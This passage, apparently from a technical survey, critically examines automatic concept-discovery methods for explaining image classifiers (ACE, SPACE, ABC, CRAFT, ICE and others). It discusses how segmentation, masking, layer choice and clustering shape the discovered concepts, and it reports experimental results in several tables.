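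Ghorbani and colleagues report no stitched images made from low-ranked concepts or from random segments of the same class, so any four pieces of zebra photos might have worked, not just those ACE chose. The examples also appear to come from the discovery images, which belong to the network's training set. Fragments of photos the network had not trained on might do less well.

### Incoherent concepts

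Ghorbani and colleagues admit that ACE sometimes returns meaningless or incoherent concepts. They call these cases rare but do not count them. The cause may be an error in one of ACE's steps, or the network may respond to a similarity that people do not see.

If the clustering failed, the concept is noise and the user can ignore it. But if the network does treat the segments as similar, the concept may be one of the more informative results, because it shows the network grouping things in a way people would not expect. The odd-one-out test would count both cases as failures.

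The incoherent concepts all ranked below the top five, but a low TCAV score does not prove that everything in the group is unimportant to the network's predictions. A CAV learned from a mixture of patterns may represent none of them well, so an important pattern can score low because ACE put it in the wrong cluster.

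## How does cutting up the image shape the concepts?

ACE can find a pattern only if SLIC cuts it out of the photo in a recognisable piece and the network, which was trained on whole images, responds to that piece roughly as it would to the same pattern in the photo. If either step fails, the pattern may end up in the wrong cluster or get a misleading TCAV score.

### Coarse and fine segments

With 15 segments per image, the police logo on a van will usually share its segment with the paintwork around it. With 80, the logo may get its own segment, but the van is split into dozens of pieces, many of them plain white paint. A van that fills half the photo is too large for one segment at any of ACE's settings, and a single segment rarely captures an arrangement of parts, such as wheels below a row of windows.

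Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, measured how much the number of segments matters. They trained three types of convolutional network to recognise defects in industrial photos and ran ACE on them with different numbers of segments. They then looked at the concepts and counted how many showed the defect. These are the shares for cracks in concrete, averaged over ten training runs of each network:

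| Segments per image | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 24% | 59% | 79% |
| 50 | 33% | 52% | 78% |
| 80 | 29% | 42% | 60% |
| 200 | 14% | 14% | 23% |
| 15, 50 and 80 combined | 45% | 63% | 83% |

Very small segments did badly on all three networks. The combination that Ghorbani and colleagues chose did better than any single setting, and it also did better in five of the six comparisons on two other datasets. This is decent support for using several resolutions, but the combined runs also had many more segments to cluster, which may explain part of the gain.

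The effect of resolution can also be erratic. In single runs on photos of metal nuts, some of which had coloured marks, ACE found the red marks with 15 segments and with 200, but not with 50. The runs also differed in the number of clusters or the compactness of the superpixels. Someone who had tried only 50 segments would have seen no sign that the network used the marks.

### Boundaries that follow colour

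SLIC draws the same boundaries whichever network we want to explain. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) shows the effects on photos from STL-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. SLIC divided the sea around a ship into a grid, because the position term in its distance formula determines the boundaries where the colour hardly changes. Felzenszwalb's algorithm, another common superpixel method, gave the door handle of a car its own superpixel. Both methods also outlined parts of a person next to the car, although none of the ten classes is for people.

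Splitting the sea may do little harm in ACE, because k-means can put the pieces back into one cluster. Splitting does more harm when the boundary is itself the pattern. A crack in concrete is a thin dark line, and a network might recognise it by the contrast with the lighter concrete on both sides. SLIC tends to separate the two colours, so one segment may contain the dark line and its neighbours only plain concrete. None of these segments then contains the contrast, and after padding the dark line borders on grey instead. Posada-Moreno and colleagues consider this loss of context one of the two main flaws of existing methods for quality control, along with the loss of scale.

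### Lost size and proportions

ACE enlarges every segment to the full input size of the network. As a result, it grouped two car windows under the same concept although one was twice as big as the other, which Ghorbani and colleagues present as a strength. This makes sense for ordinary photos, because the size of a window in the image depends mostly on how far away the car was.

In a factory, the camera usually stays at a fixed distance, so a feature's size in the image corresponds to its size on the part. A hole of one diameter may be intended, while a smaller one is a defect. ACE enlarges both to about the same size, which removes most of the size difference from the network's input.

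Enlarging can also separate segments that belong together. An average segment is enlarged about four times in each direction at the coarse setting, seven times at the middle one and nine times at the fine one. The same asphalt therefore reaches the network with three grain sizes, all much coarser than in the original photo. Convolutional filters have a fixed size in pixels, so a filter that responds to fine grain may not respond to the enlarged version at all.

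Changing the aspect ratio has a similar effect. Bianchi and colleagues point out that if a method squeezes all patches into squares, upright and horizontal pictures of the same concept can end up in different clusters.

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and aspect ratio. They take their experimental results as a sign that resizing works in practice. Those experiments used ImageNet, whose training images show objects at many sizes, so they are weak evidence for networks trained on images from a fixed camera.

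### Filling the gaps

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. Most superpixels are not rectangular, so ACE fills the rest of the rectangle around them with grey. The grey covers about 21% of the square around a round wheel and half of the rectangle around a triangular segment. The grey that Ghorbani and colleagues chose becomes zero after Inception-V3's preprocessing, but it still affects the network's activations, because the layers add constants and some filters respond to the sharp edge between the segment and the grey.

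In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how such fillings affect predictions. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photos and recorded how ResNet-50's predictions changed. When they blacked out half of each photo's squares at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares instead of the visible parts of the photo. Jain and colleagues call this *missingness bias*.

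Losing important content can't explain most of this, because the predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were removed first. Jain and colleagues checked whether the new predictions were reasonable by using a hierarchy of English words to measure how close they were in meaning to the original ones. By the time a quarter of the photo was missing, the new predictions were largely unrelated to it. The conclusions were similar for superpixels and other fill colours.

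Vision transformers can process an image with parts removed, without anything filling the gaps. They divide the image into squares and process each one as a separate token, so a user can leave some tokens out. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested kept its prediction even when large parts of the photo were missing, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of photos that transformers still classified correctly after losing tokens but that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, misclassified after masking. Part of the difference may come from the architecture, since transformers also tolerate blacked-out pixels better than convolutional networks do.

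ACE only needs the network to give similar segments similar activations, even if it classifies them incorrectly. If the grey shifted all activations by the same amount, the distances between segments would stay the same and k-means would be unaffected. But the shift probably depends on how much grey there is and on the segment's outline, so k-means could group segments by outline instead of content. Posada-Moreno and colleagues suspect this happened when they ran ACE on photos of leather, where enlargement made the geometry of the patches a common factor in the clusters.

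For the TCAV score, even a constant shift would matter, because the random photos contain no grey.

The fill also matters for tests that hide parts of an image, such as ACE's deletion test. LIME hides random combinations of segments and uses the changes in the network's predictions to estimate how much each segment contributes. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the segments ranked most important under one colour overlapped with those under another only slightly more than random selections would.

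Jain and colleagues found that retraining ResNet-50 on photos with half the squares missing reduced the bias a lot. However, the retrained network is not the one we wanted to explain.

### The shape of the mask

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the effect of the fill colour from that of the mask's shape. They masked the main object in ImageNet photos exactly along its outline and measured how often ResNet-50 still recognised the class. They then cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask hides the same amount of the image with the same colour, but its shape reveals little about the object.

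For sunglasses and obelisks, a black or grey mask in the shape of the object left accuracy surprisingly high. The mask's outline and colour were both clues, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the network had recognised the sunglasses from the face around them. For some other classes, the mask was misleading. For example, with black masks, ResNet-50 often mistook the prairie grouse for a black grouse.

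Boubekki and colleagues found a similar case on STL-10. They searched for the order of hiding superpixels that would keep the class score high for as long as possible. For one photo of a bird, the best order hid the bird first, leaving a bird-shaped hole that the network still classified as a bird.

ACE surrounds the segment with grey instead of replacing it, but the outline is just as visible. A segment cut along the edge of a tyre appears as a disc on a grey background, whatever is inside it. This may help ACE recognise tyres, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a "tyre" concept stands for rubber, tread or roundness.

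### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi propose *layer masking* as a remedy. It carries a map of the valid positions through the network along with the image, so that the network computes only with the part of the image that remains. At each convolutional layer, the procedure is:

1. Set all hidden positions to zero. The mask m is 1 at visible positions and 0 at hidden ones.
2. Fill the hidden positions next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours. Repeat this, moving outwards, until the filled border is as wide as the layer's filter. Balasubramanian and Feizi call this *neighbour padding*. It avoids the sharp edge that would otherwise set off the edge-detecting filters.
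3. Apply the convolution to the padded input.
4. Compute a new mask for the output. An output position counts as visible if the filter covered at least one visible input position. In practice this is a max-pooling of m with the filter's size and step.
5. Pass the output and the new mask on to the next layer, which starts again by setting the hidden positions to zero.

As a compromise, step 4 keeps outputs that depend partly on hidden positions, which makes the visible region grow. If the method dropped them, the region would shrink at each layer and soon disappear. ResNets limit the growth because they add a block's input to its output, and layer masking keeps only the positions visible in both.

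Near the end, the network averages each channel over all positions. A small visible region would make this average tiny, so layer masking divides it by the share of positions that are visible:

masked average = mean(x · m) / mean(m)

If a segment covers a fifth of the positions, the plain average is about a fifth of what it should be, and dividing by 0.2 corrects this.

To test the method, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid more and more pieces of ImageNet photos and recorded the accuracy of ResNet-50. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all amounts of hiding, with the pieces hidden in random order:

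| Pieces hidden | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 squares | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Layer masking did best in every row. The gap is much smaller for superpixels than for squares, probably because scattered superpixels look less like a grid. So the most striking results on missingness bias overstate the problem for methods that use superpixels. With grey squares, hiding pieces at random even did more damage than hiding the most important ones first (0.24 against 0.37), because the important pieces tend to lie together and don't form a grid.

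Layer masking also relied least on the mask's shape. Of the three methods, it had the lowest accuracy when the mask followed the object's outline and the highest when the mask was broken up. Training with grey patches made ResNet-50 robust to grey areas, but the network still relied on the outline for classes such as sunglasses.

The method also suits concept discovery because it keeps the segment at its original position and size in the photo, so the segment doesn't need to be enlarged. But ACE is a more extreme case than most of those tested here, because it removes everything except one segment, which covers between 1% and 7% of the photo on average.

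Neighbour padding can also remove too much. If a segment follows the edge of a tyre exactly, the padding extends the rubber outwards and the round outline disappears. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* therefore starts masking only after the first convolution, which lets in a narrow band of the surroundings, and shrinks any mask that covers more than a quarter of the image. If shape is part of the concept, some of the outline has to remain, so no masking method can be neutral for every concept.

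### SPACE: square slices at their original size

Posada-Moreno and colleagues avoid both enlargement and grey filling in a simpler way. Their method, SPACE, follows the same overall plan as ACE but changes most of the steps:

1. **Slicing.** SPACE cuts each image into a regular grid of n × n square patches. The cuts ignore colour, so a patch can contain a crack together with the concrete on both sides.
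2. **Selection.** It computes a saliency map with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which regions of an image raise the class score. A patch's importance is the sum of its saliency values divided by the number of its pixels with a value above zero. SPACE keeps the top 10% of patches in each image.
3. **Tiling.** It repeats each patch n times across and n times down to fill a whole image. With n = 6 and an image 210 pixels wide, 36 copies of a 35-pixel patch fill the frame, all at their original size.
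4. **Clustering.** It runs the tiled images through the network, reduces the activations to 30 numbers with principal component analysis, and groups them with OPTICS. This algorithm looks for dense regions of points, so the user does not set the number of clusters and isolated points can remain outside all of them.
5. **Scoring.** It computes TCAV scores, but the random examples are also tiled patches, taken from the other classes.

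The formula in step 2 favours patches with a few very important pixels. A patch with ten pixels at 0.9 and the rest at zero scores 0.9, while one with a hundred pixels at 0.5 scores 0.5. This suits small defects, but it means SPACE can't find anything Grad-CAM misses.

The last step addresses a problem with ACE, which compares padded segments with whole photos. Tiling creates seams where the copies meet, but these appear in both the concept examples and the random examples, so they should have little effect on the CAV. Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against using SPACE if the dataset contains features that resemble the seams.

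Tiling keeps a pattern the same size but repeats it, so a photo with one crack becomes an image with dozens. This matters little in the early layers, where each activation depends only on a small area of the image. But the experiments used activations from a layer just before the output, where each value depends on the whole image.

### SPACE compared with ACE

Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared the two methods on three public datasets. The first has 20,000 photos of cracked concrete and 20,000 of intact concrete. The other two show metal nuts and leather. In each of these, they studied the class of items with coloured marks, which has only 22 photos for nuts and 19 for leather. They trained DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 ten times on each dataset. Nearly all the networks were at least 98% accurate.

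They called a concept valid if it had more than three examples, and aligned if the examples showed the feature that defines the class. This table gives the average number of concepts per run for ACE with its usual three resolutions and for SPACE with 5 × 5 patches:

| Dataset | Network | ACE valid | ACE aligned | SPACE valid | SPACE aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | DenseNet-121 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
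| Concrete | ResNet-18 | 13.4 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Concrete | VGG-16 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| Metal nuts | DenseNet-121 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Metal nuts | ResNet-18 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Metal nuts | VGG-16 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Leather | DenseNet-121 | 9.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Leather | ResNet-18 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Leather | VGG-16 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

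A much larger share of SPACE's concepts than of ACE's is aligned, and Posada-Moreno and colleagues emphasise this. But ACE found more aligned concepts in seven of the nine rows. SPACE's advantage is that it returns far fewer irrelevant concepts. This helps someone who has to look through the list, but we would expect it from a method that discards 90% of the patches before clustering. Running ACE with the same Grad-CAM selection would show how much the square slices and the tiling contribute. The two methods also use different clustering algorithms.

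SPACE also depends on patch size. For DenseNet-121 on metal nuts, going from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 patches lowered the aligned share from 100% to 43%. Posada-Moreno and colleagues warn that patches smaller than the relevant features give poor results, so users need some idea of how large those features are.

The researchers themselves judged which concepts were aligned, and apparently knew which method had produced them. They argue that cracks and coloured marks are easy to recognise. A bigger problem is that alignment measures whether a concept matches what people intended, not what the network does. If a network relies on a shortcut, a concept that reveals the shortcut counts as a failure.

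### Importance scores and a hidden shortcut

The importance scores differed even more than the counts. For one VGG-16 network that recognised cracked concrete with 99.9% accuracy, each of two SPACE runs found a single concept, which showed cracks and had a TCAV score of 1.0. In three runs of ACE, about a fifth of the concepts showed cracks, and most of these scored close to 0. Taken at face value, this would mean that cracks make the network less likely to predict "cracked".

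Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame the segmentation, padding and enlargement. The random examples may also have contributed. In ACE these are whole images from the dataset, so unless the researchers left out the cracked class, about half would show cracks at their original size. The CAV would then point away from ordinary cracks and towards enlarged pieces with grey borders. Either way, a coherent concept can get a badly wrong score because of how its examples are prepared for the network.

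The last test used a real factory dataset with 139 photos of intact metal castings and 141 of defective ones. The defects were mostly pinholes, tiny pores in the metal. The network classified all the test photos correctly. In both runs of SPACE, pinholes were among the two most important concepts, but yellow lines along an edge and letters on the back of the part also had high scores. None of ACE's concepts specifically showed pinholes. Its coarse segments showed large areas of the part, including the yellow lines, which suggested that the network used only the lines.

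An expert told the researchers that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different letters. The network had partly learned to recognise the mould. This is the most convincing result in the paper because someone outside the analysis confirmed it, although it is a single case. The lines and letters would have counted as unaligned concepts by the standard of the earlier comparison.

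### Superpixels from activations

SPACE uses the network to select patches but not to draw their boundaries. Neuro-Activated Superpixels, a method by Boubekki and colleagues, uses the network's activations to draw the boundaries too. A convolutional layer's output is a coarse grid, and each position in it corresponds to a region of the image. The method enlarges the grids from several layers to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a list of activations from each layer. It scales each list to unit norm and divides it by the layer's number of channels plus one, because otherwise the deeper layers, which have more channels, would dominate. It then joins each pixel's lists and clusters the pixels with k-means. Neighbouring pixels in the same cluster form a superpixel.

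On the STL-10 photos, this method did not break up the sea around the ship. It gave a monkey's white tail its own superpixel and clustered it with the white fur on the monkey's back. It also put the person next to the car in the same superpixels as the wheels. Boubekki and colleagues see this as a sign that the person matters little to a network that has no class for people.

That reading is plausible but fragile, because the person did get a separate superpixel with ten clusters instead of five, or with activations from other layers. The result can also change between runs of k-means. When Boubekki and colleagues overlaid ten segmentations, the borders moved but an average segmentation was still visible. The choice of layers mattered more. Shallow layers gave superpixels that followed the edges in the image, much as colour-based methods do, and deeper layers gave simpler, more abstract regions.

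To test whether the superpixels capture whole objects, they averaged saliency maps over each superpixel, then used the result to draw a box around the bird in photos from CUBv2, a dataset of 200 bird species. Under a strict criterion, a box was correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area covered by the two boxes. Their superpixels raised the score in 14 of 15 combinations of network and saliency method, by as much as 26.8 percentage points, while SLIC raised it in only five. Under a looser criterion of 30%, their superpixels lowered the score more often than they raised it. Their superpixels therefore seem to follow an object's outline better than SLIC's do, at least when the saliency map already points to roughly the right place.

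Boubekki and colleagues designed the method to make saliency maps easier to read, not to find concepts, but one of their experiments resembles ACE. They jointly clustered the activations from all the training photos of birds. One of the ten clusters contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, and in one photo a watermark. They conclude that the network treats these as similar features related to birds. A person would probably find this cluster incoherent, so segments that match the network more closely are not necessarily easier to understand.

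### Activation-Based Concepts

Bianchi and colleagues' method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), uses activations to choose which parts of an image to cut out. In a convolutional layer, each channel produces a *feature map*, which shows where in the image that channel responds. The layer has hundreds of channels, and many respond to the same region. For each photo, ABC groups similar feature maps and averages each group, which leaves between three and eight maps.

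ABC then runs SLIC on each averaged map instead of on the photo, again at three resolutions. It marks the 5% of the map with the highest values and picks the segment that best covers this area without including much else. It then crops the original photo to the rectangle around that segment. A photo therefore yields three to eight patches, compared with up to 145 segments in ACE.

The rectangles don't need filling. They don't need resizing either, because ABC uses only the convolutional part of the network, which accepts inputs of any size, and averages each channel over all positions. This avoids most of the problems with ACE's preparation. But a rectangle around a diagonal or curved object also includes some of its surroundings.

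ABC ignores areas where the activations are low. Bianchi and colleagues say these are areas the network does not use for its prediction, but a channel can also respond strongly to something that has no effect on the class score, and ABC would still cut that out as a segment. SPACE comes closer to excluding unused areas because it uses Grad-CAM, which takes the class score into account.

ABC finds concepts with non-negative matrix factorization rather than k-means clustering. This method describes each patch as a sum of a few basic patterns of activation, and ABC treats each pattern as a concept. It tries between 7 and 20 patterns per class and keeps the number that gives the most coherent concepts. It then discards concepts whose patches are too dissimilar and merges those whose CAVs point in nearly the same direction, using thresholds that Bianchi and colleagues set by eye. In the experiments,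 with 500 ImageNet photos per class, this left 4 to 12 concepts.

In a matching game, people saw an example image and chose which of three groups of five images showed the same concept. They could choose two groups and earn half a point if one was right. Each person answered 20 questions with concepts from ABC and 20 with concepts from CRAFT, which cuts out its patches at random positions. After the researchers excluded one of the 217 participants for doing worse than guessing, the average score was 94.91% with ABC and 69.33% with CRAFT. Picking one group at random would give 33%. Individual scores also varied much more with CRAFT, where the standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 9 for ABC.

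This is a large difference in a fairly large study, although most participants were university students. However, ABC's last two steps remove the concepts that would make the game hard, while CRAFT returned its default 10 concepts per class without such a filter.

The difference nearly vanished when Bianchi and colleagues measured how deleting concepts affected the network. Across 5,000 ImageNet images from ten classes, the class score fell similarly for ABC and CRAFT. Only deleting the most important concept caused a clearly larger drop for ABC than for CRAFT. Both tests set the deleted pixels to zero, so missingness bias could account for part of the drop in either case.

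People's 26-point gain with ABC over CRAFT can't be credited to segmentation alone. The factorization, the choice of the number of concepts, the filter and the merging also affect what people see, and the study changed several of these along with the cropping. Both methods use matrix factorization, so that step alone can't explain the gain. Measuring the effect of segmentation would require running ABC's later steps on CRAFT's random patches and repeating the game.

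## How do the layer and the clustering method shape the concepts?

After ACE cuts out and enlarges the segments, it groups similar ones into concepts. The groups depend on the layer in which ACE compares the segments, the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters. A person chooses all three, so the same classifier can yield different lists of concepts.

### Early and late layers

Each activation in an early convolutional layer depends on only a few neighbouring pixels, so it mostly reflects edges, colours and fine textures. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so their activations depend on larger areas of the image and can respond to parts and whole objects. Grey asphalt and an elephant's grey skin may therefore be close together in an early layer and far apart in a late one, while a black tyre and a muddy one may start far apart and end up close together.

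Ghorbani and colleagues chose "mixed_8", the ninth of the eleven main blocks in Inception-V3, to balance the two kinds of similarity. ConceptExplainer defaults to "mixed4c", the fifth of nine such blocks in GoogleNet, and to 10 clusters per class instead of 25. Users can change both settings, and Huang and colleagues give no reason for the defaults where they list them. The example in ACE's released code uses the same network and layer, so "mixed4c" may come from there. A layer halfway through the network should favour colour and texture more than "mixed_8" does. But the networks also differ, so comparing the two sets of concepts would not isolate the effect of the layer.

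*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) argues for taking concepts from the last convolutional layer. After that layer, networks such as ResNet50 only average each channel over all positions and take a weighted sum. A step along a concept's direction therefore changes the class score by the same amount in every image, so the concept's importance is easy to state.

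For ACE, however, this would ruin the ranking. If the slope is the same in every image, it is positive in all of them or in none, so the TCAV score of any single CAV can only be 1 or 0. Moving to an earlier layer has a drawback too, because gradients become noisier with distance from the output, as *CRAFT* points out.

*CRAFT* points out that different concepts of the same class can merge in late layers. The network has to separate the classes by the time it reaches its output, so it gradually draws the activations of each class together. A cluster found in a late layer may therefore mix patterns that an earlier layer keeps apart.

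*CRAFT* first finds concepts in a late layer and measures how strongly each one is present in every image crop. If a concept is hard to understand, the method takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and looks for sub-concepts among them in an earlier layer.

In a test of this step, people looked for the odd one out among five crops. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time with the original concepts and 75% with the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Other participants improved from 61% to 67%. When asked whether a crop fitted the original concept or the sub-concept better, both sets of participants chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. These results modestly support the remedy, but some of the gain may come from splitting a group into smaller ones. A fairer test would also split the concepts a second time in the same layer.

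### Four ways to cluster

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three clustering algorithms on the segments: k-means, affinity propagation and DBSCAN. They also used a fourth, hierarchical clustering, to merge the 30 to 70 clusters that affinity propagation typically returned. The four make different assumptions:

| Algorithm | Shape of a cluster | Outliers | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Compact and roughly round | Every segment joins a cluster | The user sets it |
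| Affinity propagation | Segments close to one typical segment | Every segment joins a cluster | Follows from a setting that makes new clusters more or less costly |
| DBSCAN | Any shape, if the points are dense enough | Isolated segments stay out | Follows from a distance and a minimum number of neighbours |
| Hierarchical | Depends on how the distance between groups is defined | Every segment joins a cluster | The user picks a level of the tree |

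Affinity propagation represents each cluster with one of its segments, while k-means uses an average, which may not resemble any real segment. Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every segment on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The resulting tree could show a user that two kinds of sea merge early and that the sea and a ship's hull merge late.

DBSCAN joins points that have enough neighbours within a set distance and leaves the rest unassigned. This seems to suit ACE, which otherwise has to trim its clusters afterwards, but the same distance has to work for the whole class. Asphalt segments may be packed tightly while segments of people are spread out, so a distance that suits the asphalt could leave the people unassigned. A larger distance might join the sea to the hull through a chain of segments that show some of both.

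K-means minimises squared distances, and dividing a large, varied group often reduces these more than separating a small group from a similar neighbour. The method can therefore split a varied background into several clusters while grouping a small logo with the paintwork around it.

Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, expect clusters in activation space not to be round, which would count against k-means. Ghorbani and colleagues nevertheless preferred it, but by unstated criteria, so their preference says little about which algorithm would suit another network. (A later method uses sparse subspace clustering, which groups points that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace.)

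### Choosing the number of clusters

A small example shows how K and the starting point affect the result. Suppose each segment's activation is a single number, with three ocean segments at 0, 1 and 2, and two segments of a ship's hull at 10 and 11.

With K = 2, k-means separates the ocean from the hull. The ocean's mean is 1 and the hull's is 10.5, so the total squared error is

(1 + 0 + 1) + (0.25 + 0.25) = 2.5

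Any two of the five points can serve as the initial centres, and the result is always the same.

With K = 3, the algorithm has to split either the ocean or the hull. It can split the ocean into {0} and {1, 2} or into {0, 1} and {2}. Both give an error of 1.0, and the result depends on where the centres start. Starting at 0, 1 and 10 gives {0} and {1, 2}, while starting at 1, 2 and 10 gives {0, 1} and {2}. Starting at 2, 10 and 11 keeps the ocean whole and splits the hull. The error is then 2.0, but neither of the two steps of k-means can reduce it.

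Running k-means several times and keeping the run with the lowest error would rule out the last result, but it would not help us choose between the two ways of splitting the ocean. Neither split corresponds to anything in the data.

ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. The network might represent the three differently, but the clustering may also have separated them. K-means produces 25 clusters for every class, so if a class has fewer distinct patterns than that, some will be split. A smaller K does not necessarily prevent this. With ConceptExplainer's default of 10 clusters, the three most influential zebra concepts all showed stripes.

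A smaller K also makes each cluster broader. The average cluster grows from 290 segments at K = 25 to 725 at K = 10, so small patterns are more likely to share a cluster with something else.

The squared error can't tell us the right K, because the best achievable error never rises when we add a cluster. A common alternative is the *silhouette score*, which for each point compares two distances:

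s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a score near 0 means it lies between two clusters. A point alone in its cluster scores 0. In the example, the average silhouette is 0.87 for K = 2 and only about 0.45 for either split of the ocean, so two clusters is the better choice by this measure.

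ConceptExplainer uses this score to suggest how many groups to form when it combines similar concepts from different classes. Within each class, it keeps the fixed default of 10 clusters.

### How much does the random seed matter?

Ghorbani and colleagues do not report how much ACE's concepts change with the random seed, K or the layer, so their paper doesn't show whether a second run on the same police van images would return the same concepts. The closest measurements come from Holzapfel and colleagues, whose method, CENDRe, finds concepts in time series instead of images.

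They trained one-dimensional convolutional networks on signals such as vibration recordings from machine bearings. To measure sensitivity, they used synthetic signals with known patterns planted in them, such as a circular bump in a noisy wave or a peak in a certain frequency band. They could then check whether the discovered concepts matched the planted patterns, which is impossible with ordinary photos because nobody knows in advance which patterns a network has learned.

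CENDRe describes each moment of the signal by joining the activations from several layers, without cutting the signal into segments. This avoids relying on a single layer, although the user still has to choose which layers to include. K-means first groups the moments into many small clusters, 50 by default. The default version then merges these into concepts by hierarchical clustering, with the number of concepts that gives the highest average silhouette. Another version merges them with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that considers many distance thresholds instead of one.

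The user no longer sets the number of concepts but does set the number of small clusters, J. Holzapfel and colleagues varied J from 11 to 3,200 on four synthetic datasets, with 11 seeds each, and calculated how much of the variation in the results came from J and how much from the seed. These are the average shares of the variance:

| Result | Silhouette version: J | Silhouette version: seed | HDBSCAN version: J | HDBSCAN version: seed |
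|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with planted patterns | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Correctness of importance scores | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Number of concepts | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

J hardly mattered compared with the seed in the silhouette version, but it mattered much more with HDBSCAN. On one dataset, each doubling of J added 3.7 concepts on average, or roughly 30 over the whole range. So an algorithm that sets the number of concepts automatically can still depend heavily on another setting.

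The 0.70 for the seed is harder to interpret because, in these experiments, the seed also determined how the network was trained. Each seed therefore produced a different network, which may have learned different patterns. So 0.70 is an upper limit on the share due to randomness in the clustering, and the true share could be far smaller. These figures are also shares of the variation, so they do not show how much the results varied.

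The sensitivity analysis did not test different layers or different fixed values of K, the number of clusters. In the main experiments, Holzapfel and colleagues included a version of CENDRe that used ordinary k-means with a fixed K, and it matched the planted patterns slightly better than the versions that chose K automatically. But they tried five values of K and reported the one with the best match. A user who doesn't know the patterns could not choose K this way.

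None of this measures ACE's stability, because ACE uses different data, preparation and clustering. One could measure it by keeping the network and the segments fixed, rerunning k-means with different seeds, and counting how often the same segments end up together. Repeating this for several values of K and several layers would take little computation compared with training the CAVs.

### Should a segment belong to only one concept?

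K-means assigns each segment to exactly one cluster. *CRAFT* lists this among ACE's main limitations, since a segment may show both a wheel and some white paintwork. ACE segments images at three resolutions, which helps a little because a finer segment may contain only the wheel. But segmentation can't separate patterns that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour red and a striped texture.

The alternative is to describe each activation as a mixture. Suppose that a layer has only two channels, that the centre of the "wheel" cluster is (4, 0) and that the centre of the "paint" cluster is (0, 4). A segment that shows both has the activation (3, 2). Its squared distance is 5 to the wheel centre and 13 to the paint centre, so k-means calls it a wheel and the paint disappears from the description. As a mixture, the segment is

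(3, 2) = 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 4)

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which ABC also uses, finds such mixtures when the directions themselves are unknown. It approximates a table of activations V by the product of two smaller tables:

minimise ‖V − SP‖, where no entry of S or P is negative

Each row of P is a direction in activation space that represents one concept. Each row of S gives the amount of each concept in one row of V. K-means solves the same problem but requires every row of S to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

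A factorization can also avoid some duplicate concepts. If faint stripes have the activation (1, 0) and bold stripes (4, 0), k-means may put them in separate clusters, whereas NMF can represent both as different amounts of one direction.

Invertible concept-based explanation (ICE), by Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, applies NMF to ACE's problem but uses whole images instead of segments. It runs each image through the network and treats the activations at each position of the last convolutional layer as a separate row of V, so a layer with 7 × 7 positions gives 49 rows per image. To show a concept to the user, ICE highlights the positions where the concept's amount is high.

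*FICNN* (2023) correctly reports that ICE factorizes feature maps, whereas ACE uses clustering. *CRAFT* objects that ICE would treat grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts. This doesn't seem to follow from ICE's own description, in which all positions share the same directions, so similar grass should get the same concept wherever it appears.

*CRAFT* is closer to ACE. It averages each channel over the positions of a random crop and uses one row of V per crop. It ranks concepts by randomly reducing their amounts and measuring how much the class score varies, which includes the effects of concepts acting together. TCAV instead relies on the slope at a single point.

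### Evidence for mixtures

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues tested how much information each approach keeps. They replaced the activations of ResNet50 with the approximation SP, ran the rest of the network and compared its predictions with the original ones. They used between 5 and 50 concepts per class, on ImageNet and on a dataset of bird species. K-means did worst, NMF did better, and principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative amounts, did best.

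This is what we would expect, since a single label per position carries less information than a mixture. Whether people understand the mixtures is a separate matter. In a study with 157 participants, people saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to find the same concept among five from that class. Guessing would give 20%:

| Network and data | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
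| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
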